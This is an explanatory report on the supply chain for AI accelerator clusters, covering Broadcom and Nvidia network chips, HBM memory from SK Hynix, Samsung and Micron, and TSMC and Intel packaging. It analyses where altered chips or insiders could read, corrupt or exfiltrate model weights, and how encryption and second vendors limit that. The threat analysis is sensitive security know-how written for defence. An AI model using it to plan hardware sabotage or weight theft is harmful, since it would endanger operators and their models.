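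Broadcom has agreed to supply network and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031, according to a company filing quoted in a reader comment on IEEE ComSoc's article. Broadcom also helps develop Google's TPUs, so it will contribute to both the accelerators and the network in the same clusters.

### Why a switch handles data from many accelerators

Connecting every pair of accelerators directly would take billions of cables in a large cluster. Switches avoid this by collecting traffic from many machines and forwarding each piece towards its destination.

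The Next Platform gives the example of a network of Tomahawk 6 chips with 131,072 accelerators, each with one 200-gigabit connection. A Tomahawk 6 has 512 ports at that speed. In the lower layer, each switch uses 256 ports for accelerators and 256 for links to the upper layer:

lower layer: 131,072 ÷ 256 = 512 switches

Upper-layer switches use all 512 ports for links to the lower layer, so half as many are enough:

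upper layer: 131,072 ÷ 512 = 256 switches

The total is 768 switch chips, or one for every 171 accelerators. TrendForce cites a price of under $20,000 each, so the chips would cost no more than about $15 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the accelerators. Operators who want faster connections build several copies of the network, called planes, and divide each accelerator's traffic among them. At 1.6 terabits per second per accelerator, they would need eight planes and 6,144 switch chips.

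A lower-layer switch carries everything its 256 accelerators send over that plane. An upper-layer switch connects to every lower-layer switch and can carry a small part of the traffic from every accelerator in the cluster. One altered chip would therefore handle only a fraction of the data, but an alteration to the Tomahawk 6 design could affect all 768 chips, and so the whole network.

Production figures lead to a similar conclusion. Shipments of 1.6-terabit Ethernet ports for AI clusters have passed a million, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026). A 102.4-terabit chip has 64 such ports, so roughly 16,000 chips would provide a million.

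### What network chips can read and change

Without encryption, every chip on the path can read and change the data. Network equipment adds checksums to catch accidental errors, but these offer little protection against deliberate changes, because a chip that alters a message can calculate a new checksum to match.

Vaidya lists several ways to encrypt Ethernet traffic in AI clusters, which protect against different parties. MACsec normally encrypts data on each cable separately, and each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next cable. This protects against someone tapping a cable but not against an altered switch. PSP, a protocol from Google, and the security layer of Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks, can encrypt data from one NIC to another. Addresses, sizes and timing remain visible to the switches in between, but the contents do not.

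| Part | No encryption | Encryption on each cable | Encryption from NIC to NIC | Encryption before data reaches the NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC, or DPU used as one | Reads and changes contents | Reads and changes contents | Reads and changes contents | Sees addresses and timing |
| Switch ASIC | Reads and changes contents | Reads and changes contents | Sees addresses and timing | Sees addresses and timing |
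| Optical signal processor | Reads and changes contents | Sees scrambled data | Sees addresses and timing | Sees addresses and timing |

Where the table says that a chip sees only addresses and timing or scrambled data, the receiver would notice and reject any change to the contents. The NIC could do more because it usually encrypts the data itself and holds the keys. In AI clusters, it also commonly copies data directly from an accelerator's memory, so readable data passes through it even on a fully encrypted network. Only having the CPU or accelerator encrypt the data before it reaches the NIC would prevent this, but that would take processing time that operators prefer to use for the model.

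An altered DPU would be more useful to an attacker than an altered simple NIC, because a DPU often handles storage traffic too and usually connects to networks outside the cluster. The switches between accelerators tend to sit on a closed network, so an attacker who had altered one would still need a way to get stolen weights out.

Operators can't always encrypt data from NIC to NIC. If they want switches to add up partial results, they have to give up encryption for that traffic or trust the switches with the keys.

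Switches can also disrupt a cluster whose traffic is encrypted. They can delay or discard data, and newer designs rely on them to change some of it. Vaidya describes switches that remove the contents of a packet (a small unit of data) when a queue is too long, then forward the header so that the receiver can request another copy. Other switches write congestion reports into packets, and NICs adjust their speed in response. A switch could slow a cluster down by writing false reports, even if it couldn't read the data. An executive at Nebius, quoted by Nvidia, says Spectrum-6 is meant to keep GPUs in step "so one slow link doesn’t stall an entire job". The network can route around a link that has plainly failed, but an intermittent slowdown would be harder to trace.

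### Chips in the optical links

Copper cables can carry such fast signals only a few metres, so longer links use optical fibre. A module at each end converts between electrical signals and light. Each module usually contains a digital signal processor that reconstructs signals degraded in transit, and so handles every bit that crosses the link.

Broadcom and Marvell are leading suppliers of these processors and also design switch chips. Broadcom introduced a new processor, Taurus, at an optical industry conference in 2026, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Ramps AI Infrastructure With 102.4 Tbps Switch Shipments*. Makers of optical modules can buy the same processor and sell to customers of different switch companies, so two networks with different brands of switch may still use the same processor.

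Co-packaged optics move the conversion between electrical signals and light into the switch's package and generally remove the separate signal processor. The main attraction is lower power use. A Broadcom product manager told The Next Platform that optics use about 70% of a network's power. Cloud companies in the United States and China have tested a version of Tomahawk 5 with co-packaged optics, and Nvidia offers Spectrum-6 with or without them.

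Co-packaged optics remove one point where a supplier must be trusted, but they tie the optics to the switch. An operator who distrusts a supplier of ordinary optical modules can replace them with another supplier's, but may have to replace the whole switch if the optics are co-packaged.

Lasers are among the few network parts that Broadcom makes itself. Its plant in Breinigsville, Pennsylvania, is the only source of the indium phosphide wafers in its fibre-optic products. A faulty or sabotaged laser could break a link but could not interpret the data on it, so an attacker at that plant could disrupt a network but not steal its data.

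### Does a second switch vendor add independence?

If an operator uses both Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Cisco's G300, and TSMC makes both, the two chips still have separate designs and mask sets, so a change to Broadcom's chip would not affect Cisco's. Using a second vendor therefore protects against many attacks, including some from inside the foundry.

Using both Broadcom and Cisco chips provides much less protection against an attacker who can change a library or production recipe that both chips use. The chips may not share such files even though TSMC makes both, because designers can choose different versions of a process and write some circuits themselves. Someone with wide access to TSMC's central systems could still try to alter both designs. The chances of a Broadcom compromise and a Cisco compromise are therefore linked, and multiplying them as if they were independent would make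 the network look safer than it is.

The protection a second vendor provides also depends on how the operator arranges the switches. If each vendor supplies a different cluster, an attack through one vendor doesn't reach the other's cluster. If one vendor supplies the lower layer and the other the upper layer, traffic that crosses both layers passes through both vendors' chips, and unencrypted data is exposed to either. The second vendor then adds a party the operator must trust without reducing what the first can reach. Giving each vendor its own plane is a compromise, because each handles part of the data from every accelerator, but if one vendor's switches fail, the others can keep the cluster running more slowly.

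A separate switch vendor helps most when an attack needs an altered NIC and an altered switch to work together. If a cluster uses only Nvidia products, Nvidia designs both. With Broadcom or Cisco switches, the attacker would have to compromise a second designer or alter both chips at TSMC.

Using switches from a second foundry would weaken that remaining link, but buyers have little choice. Of the competitors The Next Platform discusses, it connects only Huawei with a foundry other than TSMC, and US export controls confine Huawei to SMIC and its older processes. Encrypting data from NIC to NIC is a more practical defence against theft, because it hides the data from every switch, whoever made it. It also makes the NIC the most important network chip to trust, and in Nvidia's racks the NIC comes from Nvidia, which also designed the GPU.

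## Who makes the high-bandwidth memory?

Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in Western AI clusters: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron. Buyers therefore have more choice of memory than of accelerator dies, which nearly all come from TSMC. But TSMC now makes part of SK Hynix's newest stacks, and from 2027 it will make the same part for Micron. (Chinese firms, including CXMT and Huawei, are building a separate supply.)

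### How an HBM stack works

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. HBM is faster because it sits next to the accelerator and has many more connections. A standard memory module sends data over 64 wires at a time, while an HBM4 stack uses 2,048.

TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, an examination of memory from a Blackwell server, found 12 memory dies on top of one base die. The stack was Micron's HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Each die stores 24 gigabits:

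12 × 24 gigabits = 288 gigabits = 36 gigabytes

Rubin's 288 GB is exactly eight times as much. A Rubin GPU with 12-high stacks therefore contains 96 memory dies and 8 base dies.

To build a stack, the memory maker etches thousands of holes through each memory wafer and fills them with metal to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It grinds the wafers thinner than a human hair, stacks and bonds the dies on a base die, and tests the result. The finished stack then goes to a packaging house, which mounts it beside the accelerator.

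When the GPU needs data, it sends an address to the base die, which passes the request up to the right memory die and returns the answer. A memory die handles only the data it stores, but the base die handles everything that enters or leaves the stack. In Rubin, each connection carries about 9.4 gigabits a second:

2,048 × 9.4 gigabits per second ÷ 8 ≈ 2.4 terabytes per second

Eight stacks give the GPU its 19.2 terabytes a second.

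### Where each company makes its stacks

| Company | Memory dies | HBM4 base die | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | South Korea | TSMC | South Korea |
| Samsung | South Korea | Samsung's own foundry, 4 nm | South Korea |
| Micron | Taiwan and Japan | Micron | Probably Taiwan, with Singapore from 2027 |

Korean export statistics help show where HBM is produced. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that Bernstein, a research firm, attributes exports from South Chungcheong province to Samsung, which packages its HBM there, and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi to SK Hynix. In September 2026, 22% of the country's HBM exports went to Malaysia, so some stacks pass through a third country. Bernstein thinks much of that share came from SK Hynix.

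According to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the company makes its most advanced DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and a stacking and test plant in Singapore will contribute from 2027. Micron also expects the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in mid-2027.

Someone at a stacking plant could damage stacks or substitute a die, but only in the stacks that plant handles.

### Shares of the whole HBM market

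Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of HBM revenue:

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| July to September 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| October to December 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| January to March 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| April to June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein's growth rates of 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK Hynix imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Counterpoint, however, estimated that SK Hynix's second-quarter HBM revenue was 50% higher than Samsung's. Comparing Counterpoint's second-quarter estimate with Bernstein's for the third therefore shows a large change in three months, but part of it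 comes from the firms' different methods.

Assuming Micron's sales were unchanged, applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares gives a third-quarter HBM split of about 47% for SK Hynix, 37% for Samsung and 15% for Micron. Two other statements fit this estimate. Samsung told investors on 29 October that its HBM share had probably caught up with its share of all DRAM (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"*), which Counterpoint puts at 38% (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). A Counterpoint director quoted in the second article expects Samsung to regain first place in 2027, so SK Hynix presumably still held it in November.

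Revenue shares are an imperfect guide to how many accelerators contain each company's memory. Samsung used to price its 12-high HBM3E about 30% below SK Hynix's, so its 22% of revenue in late 2025 could have been nearly 29% of the stacks. Installed fleets also include memory from earlier sales. SK Hynix averaged 57% of revenue over the five quarters in the table, and a company that bought steadily through that period would have roughly half or more of its memory from SK Hynix.

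### HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin

Forecasts of who would supply the memory for Rubin changed sharply during 2026. In late January, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Supply About Two-Thirds of NVIDIA HBM4* (2026) relayed a Korean report that SK Hynix's share would be close to 70%. SK Hynix publicised a similar forecast from the bank UBS.

By 23 June, Samsung had become the first to pass Nvidia's tests and had begun shipping, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). SK Hynix had trouble synchronising the signals between its stack and the GPU, which delayed mass production to the third quarter, and TrendForce cut its forecast of the company's HBM4 shipments for the year "significantly". But *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company began mass-production shipments to Nvidia at the end of June.

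Nobody has published a measured split for Rubin since then, but Samsung's results allow a rough comparison. HBM4 made up about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter. To match Samsung's HBM4 revenue, SK Hynix would have needed HBM4 to make up between 47% (on the shares estimated above) and 69% (on Bernstein's figures) of its own HBM revenue. That was SK Hynix's first full quarter of mass HBM4 shipments, so Samsung was probably the largest supplier. Samsung's total includes stacks for other customers, such as AMD, so its share of Rubin may differ. SK Hynix may also have regained some share, because exports from its provinces nearly doubled between August and September.

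Early reports disagreed about whether Micron would supply Rubin. Zuhair, in *The Memory Industry Is at a Turning Point*, repeated a rumour that Micron's share would fall to zero because of problems with its base die. Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, said in May 2026 that HBM4 shipments for Vera Rubin had begun in March (S&P Global, 2026). Micron is therefore a supplier, but its share is probably small, because TrendForce said in June that most of Micron's HBM capacity was still making HBM3E.

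In August, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more stacks with only eight memory dies (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). With the same 24-gigabit dies, each stack would hold 24 GB. A GPU with eight of these stacks would have 192 GB of memory instead of 288 and 64 memory dies instead of 96, but the same number of base dies.

### Why TSMC makes memory parts

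In earlier generations, memory makers generally produced the base die themselves, on a process similar to the one for their memory dies. HBM4 has twice as many connections as HBM3E and runs them faster, so the base die benefits from the quicker, more efficient transistors of a logic process. Samsung has its own foundry for such chips, but SK Hynix has no comparable one and turned to TSMC.

Reports differ on whether Micron or TSMC makes Micron's base dies because they refer to different generations. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) state that the company designs and manufactures both the base die and the memory dies of HBM4 in-house. For the next version, HBM4E, Micron has chosen TSMC to make the base die of both its standard and customised products. Bhatia confirmed this in May, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E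 Ramp with TSMC* (2026). EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) reported that Micron's October roadmap still put HBM4E in 2027.

An AI company that uses Micron as an alternative to SK Hynix will then depend on TSMC for both companies' base dies. UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41% of HBM by capacity in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%. If those shares applied to HBM4E, and SK Hynix stayed with TSMC, TSMC would make the base dies for as much as 59% of the memory, more than any single memory company would supply. The actual figure for 2027 will be lower, because older generations will still be on sale.

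An attacker at TSMC could compromise both companies' base dies at once only through something the two designs share, such as a cell library. The same is true of switch chips from two vendors.

TSMC already makes the main die of every Rubin GPU, so making SK Hynix's base dies too doesn't increase the number of GPUs it could affect. But it does mean that TSMC makes the chips at both ends of the connection between GPU and memory. If an attack needed an altered GPU and an altered base die to work together, a single intruder at TSMC might manage it with SK Hynix's stacks, but would also have to get into Samsung to do it with Samsung's.

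Custom base dies will involve more companies. Micron will let customers adapt the HBM4E base die, which it says "requires close collaboration with customers". The memory maker, the accelerator designer and the foundry would then all contribute to the design or manufacture of that die.

### What an altered die could do

A single memory die holds about 1% of a Rubin GPU's data, and only in fragments, because the GPU spreads its data across many dies for speed. A compromised die could corrupt or lose those fragments. But the memory maker prints the same circuit on every die, so a change to the mask set could affect all 96 of the GPU's memory dies. Memory dies have little spare room and use a manufacturing process designed for storage, so a complicated trojan would be hard to fit.

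The base die is a better place for a malicious circuit, because all the stack's data passes through it and its logic process allows more complex circuits than older base dies had. To get stolen data out, a thief would still need to control something else, such as a program on the same GPU or an altered NIC.

An attacker could corrupt data without such help. In a common 16-bit number format, changing just the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. An error that large would probably visibly ruin a calculation. Choosing a small change that benefits the attacker is even harder in memory than in a GPU, because software decides where in memory to put each weight.

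An altered base die could also stop working when it receives a trigger. Technicians can't replace a stack inside a finished package, so the operator would lose the whole accelerator.

No trojan in a commercial HBM stack is publicly known. The possibilities above follow from how a stack works and from research on simpler chips, so they are reasonable evidence of what an attacker could do but very weak evidence of how likely an attack is. Teardowns don't supply the missing evidence. TechInsights studied the structure and materials of Micron's package, which can confirm how many dies it contains and how they connect. Checking every transistor in a base die would be a far bigger job and would provide little evidence about other versions of the stack.

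### Error correction and memory encryption

Memory sometimes loses bits by accident. When a GPU stores a block of data, it can calculate a few check bits and store them too, then repeat the calculation when it reads the block back. Such codes typically correct one wrong bit and detect two. Recent HBM dies also correct some errors internally.

These methods use no secret, so an altered base die could change the data and then change the check bits to match. An altered memory die would run the error check on its own data. Error correction would still catch changes that left the data and check bits mismatched, and a rise in reported errors on GPUs with one company's memory might prompt an investigation.

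If the GPU encrypted data before sending it to the memory stack and kept the key on its own die, the stack would hold only scrambled data, although its base die could still observe addresses and timing. Encryption alone doesn't reveal tampering, because the GPU would decrypt an altered block into wrong numbers and use them. To detect tampering, the GPU would also need to store an authentication tag for each block, which is a short code that nobody can calculate without the key. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes would add an eighth to the data stored and moved. The GPU would also have to track each block's version, or the memory could return an old block with its old, valid tag.

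| What the memory does | Error correction | Encryption alone | Encryption with tags and version checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses one bit by accident | Corrects it | No help | Detects it |
| Copies readable data | No help | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Changes data and check bits together | No help | Usually makes the result unpredictable | Detects it |
| Returns old data | No help | No help | Detects it |
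| Stops working | No help | No help | No help |

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, leave HBM unencrypted even in confidential computing mode, which is meant to hide a customer's data from the cloud company. Nvidia considered memory inside the package safe from ordinary physical attacks. That is reasonable for an attacker who opens a server, but it doesn't protect against the company that made the memory. The encryption Nvidia advertises for the Rubin rack covers links between devices, not the HBM stacks inside each package. Customers increasingly rely on these protections. Nvidia announced in August that Apple's Private Cloud Compute now uses its confidential computing for AI.

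### Three suppliers in one cluster

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron compete with one another and develop their own memory processes, so their memory dies are more independent of one another than chips from two TSMC fabs. Samsung used a newer generation of DRAM than its rivals for its first HBM4, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). An attacker inside one company would have no obvious way to alter another's memory dies.

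A cluster that mixes their stacks is nevertheless exposed to all three. Suppose that each GPU has memory from only one company, and that one of them supplies a share s of the GPUs. If a job runs on n GPUs chosen at random, the chance that it uses at least one of that company's is:

1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>

If a company makes the memory in 15% of GPUs and the GPUs are mixed at random, the chance that a job uses at least one GPU with that company's memory is 73% for a job on eight GPUs and over 99.99% for a job that fills a rack of 72. Real racks may be less mixed, because manufacturers tend to use up one delivery before starting the next. An operator that knew whose memory was in each rack could keep its most sensitive models on the racks it trusted most.

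How much the 15% matters depends on the attacker's aim. Disabling those GPUs would leave 85% of the cluster, on which the operator could restart its work. Corruption could spread further, because GPUs in a training run combine their results at every step. If the aim were theft, each copy of a model would have only 15% of its weights in the company's memory, but AI companies run many copies. If software distributed the weights differently across the GPUs in each copy, 30 copies would together put about 99% of the weights in that memory.

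Memory suppliers also sell to competing accelerator makers. UBS expected SK Hynix to be the first supplier of HBM3E for versions of Google's latest TPU, and Micron had six HBM customers by September 2025. An AI company that uses both Nvidia GPUs and TPUs may therefore have memory from the same firm in both.

Having three suppliers helps investigators, who could run the same calculation on GPUs with memory from different suppliers and compare the answers. But even a buyer with good reason to distrust one supplier would struggle to get enough stacks from the other two. TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) judged that no single supplier could meet Rubin's needs, and Samsung has already sold its entire HBM output for 2027.

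## Who packages the chips, and what could be changed there?

A packaging plant joins an accelerator's logic dies and memory stacks. TSMC leads in packaging as well as fabrication, but in 2026 it began passing more of the most delicate packaging work to outside firms, and Intel is winning customers for a rival method. As a result, more companies handle the dies before they are sealed into a package. Their staff cannot practically alter a finished die's circuits, but they control which dies go into the package and what connects them.

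### CoWoS step by step

Packaging starts with the interposer, which in its simplest form is a slice of silicon with fine wires and vertical connections to its underside, but no transistors. Nvidia's largest GPUs use a version called CoWoS-L, whose interposer is mostly organic material, with small silicon bridges where two dies need the densest wiring. Older factory equipment is good enough for making interposers, so foundries such as Taiwan's UMC can make them too.

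In the chip-on-wafer step, machines place the logic dies and HBM stacks on a wafer of interposers and bond them through many thousands of microscopic solder joints. They then encase the dies in a protective compound and cut the wafer into modules. After that, it is very hard to remove a single die without leaving damage.

The wafer-on-substrate step joins each module to a substrate, which spreads the module's tiny connections out to the wider spacing of a circuit board. The substrate is a small, dense board with alternating layers of copper and insulating film. Nearly all high-end substrates use film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. Losing this film would disrupt the whole industry. Because the film contains no circuits, a saboteur at Ajinomoto could not read or change data, but might make packages fail early.

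At final test, machines run the finished package at different speeds and temperatures. Many accelerators also go through a system-level test, which runs software much as a customer would.

| Step | Main firms | What staff there could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer | TSMC, UMC | The wiring between dies |
| Chip-on-wafer | TSMC, increasingly ASE and SPIL | Which dies go in, and how well the joints hold |
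| Substrate | Ibiden, Shinko, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB, Kinsus, AT&S, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Power and signal wiring in and out of the package |
| Wafer-on-substrate | TSMC, ASE, SPIL, Amkor | The joints between module and substrate |
| Final test | KYEC, ASE, SPIL, Amkor | Which packages ship |

KYEC (King Yuan Electronics), a Taiwanese test specialist, has long tested Nvidia's GPUs. ASE and SPIL belong to the same holding company, so the table lists fewer independent companies than names.

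### Capacity and Nvidia's share

Packaging firms measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) cites a projection that TSMC's capacity will grow from about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 to between 130,000 and 140,000 by the end of 2026. Asiae's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* gives a lower range, 90,000 to 120,000, probably because it describes mid-year capacity.

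Nvidia has reportedly reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, which TrendForce puts at more than half of TSMC's capacity for the year. The true share may be well above half. If monthly capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 135,000 wafers, the total for the year would be:

12 × (70,000 + 135,000) ÷ 2 = 1.23 million wafers

Nvidia would then have about two-thirds of CoWoS capacity, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 58.5% for 2025. *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* (Chen and Chen) reports that Nvidia's majority extends into 2027. But Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall that year, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

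Forecasts for later years also point to rapid growth. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) roughly agrees with investors cited by TrendForce, who expect 220,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. According to TrendForce, TSMC itself forecast in May that capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold over five years.

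TSMC now operates ten advanced packaging facilities, including one in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that the first plant there is already in mass production and that the county government plans a larger packaging cluster. Growth this fast brings in many new staff, machines and contractors, which probably makes vetting harder.

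Even so, TrendForce cites an estimate that CoWoS supply will fall about 20% short of demand in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and in September Chen found that the shortage had not ended.

A rough calculation shows how many accelerators one packaging line can reach. TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in volume production have an interposer 5.5 times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure (about 858 square millimetres). Dividing the area of a 300-millimetre wafer by the area of one interposer gives an upper limit:

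70,700 ÷ (5.5 × 858) ≈ 15

Rectangles waste space at the edge of a round wafer, so perhaps ten would fit on each wafer. If each package holds one GPU, a line that processes 4,000 wafers a month would package about 40,000 GPUs a month, enough for one of the 100-megawatt data centres Nvidia describes. That line would be equivalent to only about 3% of TSMC's expected year-end capacity. A single line could therefore matter a great deal to one AI company while handling a small share of world output.

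### TSMC outsources chip-on-wafer

For years ASE, SPIL and Amkor did wafer-on-substrate work under licence from TSMC, which kept most chip-on-wafer work for itself. In August 2026 the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that TSMC had decided to send much more chip-on-wafer work to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), including ASE. According to Asiae, the change began at the start of August.

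Asiae reports that TSMC did all chip-on-wafer work itself before August, but Xu, in *台积电扩大AI芯片CoW封装外包，产能瓶颈有望缓解*, relays an ETNews report that TSMC had already outsourced a small amount. An earlier TrendForce report supports ETNews, describing TSMC as outsourcing some products with simpler wiring layers. Both accounts of the August change rely on unnamed industry sources.

Some chip designers want ASE or SPIL to do the whole CoWoS process, according to a June report in Taiwan's *Mirror Daily*, relayed by TrendForce. TSMC would still fabricate the wafers but would ship them straight to one of those two companies. The newspaper's sources say the idea came from the designers rather than TSMC, and they name AMD as one of the customers backing ASE and SPIL as they build chip-on-wafer lines.

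Outsourcing eases the bottleneck because fabs can make logic wafers faster than TSMC can package them. New lines at ASE and Amkor can start packaging the excess wafers without waiting for TSMC to build more plants. ASE plans to spend $10.5 billion on equipment and facilities in 2026, nearly double the previous year, Asiae reports. TSMC's C.C. Wei has welcomed the extra capacity from competitors, which makes commercial sense because TSMC can sell more wafers if other companies package them.

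The drawback of outsourcing chip-on-wafer work is that more people gain access to loose dies. An OSAT that does only wafer-on-substrate work receives modules in which TSMC has already bonded and encased the dies. One that does chip-on-wafer work receives the logic dies, memory stacks and interposers separately, so its staff could swap one before sealing the package. If wafers go straight to ASE or SPIL, TSMC never sees the assembled product and cannot compare it with what it sent.

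Like a second fab, each outside packaging company adds a party that must be trusted without removing the need to trust TSMC. It also lets investigators compare packages from different sites, which would be most useful if the customer had recorded where each package came from.

Packaging in the United States is growing under a similar arrangement. TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor for advanced packaging in Arizona (Wang 2026, *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand*). Amkor plans a $7 billion plant that will work with TSMC's fab there. Until Arizona has enough packaging capacity, some wafers made there will still have to be packaged in Taiwan, so an American-made GPU die can pass through the same packaging plants as a Taiwanese one.

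TSMC's planned successor to CoWoS, called CoPoS, may bring in other companies. It will use large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, and pilot production is due in mid-2027. TSMC is reportedly working on glass substrates with Ibiden and the display maker Innolux (Chen 2026, *TSMC reportedly teams with Ibiden, Innolux to push CoPoS, glass substrates*).

### Intel's EMIB

Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate. The bridges sit under the edges of neighbouring dies and connect them only where they need dense wiring, so EMIB uses much less silicon than a full interposer and could be cheaper. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through each bridge so that the bridge can carry power as well as data.

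At a briefing on 4 December 2026, Intel said it had begun making the first batches of an EMIB-T package about 120 millimetres on each side, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). Intel did not name the customer and plans to raise production in 2027. *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (Kwon, 2026) reports that such a package contains 20 bridges, compared with 12 in the earlier 80-millimetre size. Intel has also tested HBM from all three major makers for this class of package, though each finished accelerator will need its own tests.

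Intel describes the new package as nine reticles in size. That figure isn't directly comparable to TSMC's 5.5 because, according to GeekRadar, Intel counts the combined area of the compute and memory silicon, while TSMC counts the area of the interposer.

Several large AI companies are interested in Intel's EMIB packaging. Google has reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its next TPU, codenamed Humufish (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) gives 2028 as the year for that order. Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB in November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*).

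It is less clear which Microsoft chips will use EMIB. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology* names EMIB-T and the successors to Microsoft's Maia accelerator and Cobalt CPU. GeekRadar objects that Microsoft's announcement specifies neither the chip nor the type of package, so the agreement shows only that Microsoft intends to use EMIB for some of its future chips.

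Intel may already be packaging accelerators that TSMC would otherwise have packaged. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) relays a report that some packaging orders have moved to Intel's plants in Malaysia. As evidence, analysts cite about $1.3 billion of HBM shipped to Malaysia, compared with less than $3 billion shipped to Taiwan. They believe only Intel can mount HBM at scale in Malaysia. If they are right, many of the Korean memory stacks sent to Malaysia go to Intel, but the evidence is circumstantial because trade figures show the destination country and not the factory.

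An AI company that buys both CoWoS and EMIB accelerators gains some protection, because an attacker at one packaging company would not reach the accelerators packaged by the other. But the two supply chains overlap. TSMC fabricates the TPU's logic, and ASE, one of TSMC's packaging partners, has offered to buy substrates and do assembly and final testing for EMIB-T customers. A customer who chose EMIB to avoid those partners could therefore still depend on one.

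EMIB also makes the substrate more sensitive, because an EMIB substrate contains silicon bridges that carry data between dies, while an ordinary one contains only wires and insulation. Each additional firm that helps place the bridges is another that could substitute one. Unimicron is working with two Japanese suppliers to prepare EMIB-T for mass production. TrendForce cites a report that its initial goal is for about half of its substrates to work. By December, Intel said the share of substrates that work was ahead of its year-end target.

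### Could someone at a packaging plant insert a trojan?

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for NIST, the US standards agency, makes the most direct argument against it. The paper states that attackers can insert trojan circuits into a chip only in "the pre-packaging stages", which it lists as design, integration and manufacturing. However, it also defines manufacturing to include packaging, so the boundary is not entirely clear.

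A packaging plant has no equipment to print new transistors on a finished die. Engineers can rewire individual dies with a focused ion beam, as they do to repair prototypes, but this is far too slow for thousands of accelerators.

But an accelerator package contains many dies, and Rekhi and colleagues restrict their example to circuits "inserted into the chip", leaving aside the possibility that someone adds or replaces a die. Researchers who study chiplets, the smaller dies that designers combine in one package, take this risk seriously. *ToSHI* (2022), a survey by Vashistha and colleagues, lists threats to chiplets, to interposers and to the complete package, along with possible defences. It does not show that anyone has carried out such an attack on a GPU.

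Criminals have profited from hiding an extra chip in a much simpler product, an ordinary-looking payment card. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi et al., 2015) examines forged cards from a fraud that came to light in 2011. Each card contained a chip from a stolen card and a second chip that intercepted its communication with the shop's terminal. About 40 such cards turned up. But a payment card has only a few slow electrical contacts, while a Rubin GPU has more than 16,000 data connections to its memory alone.

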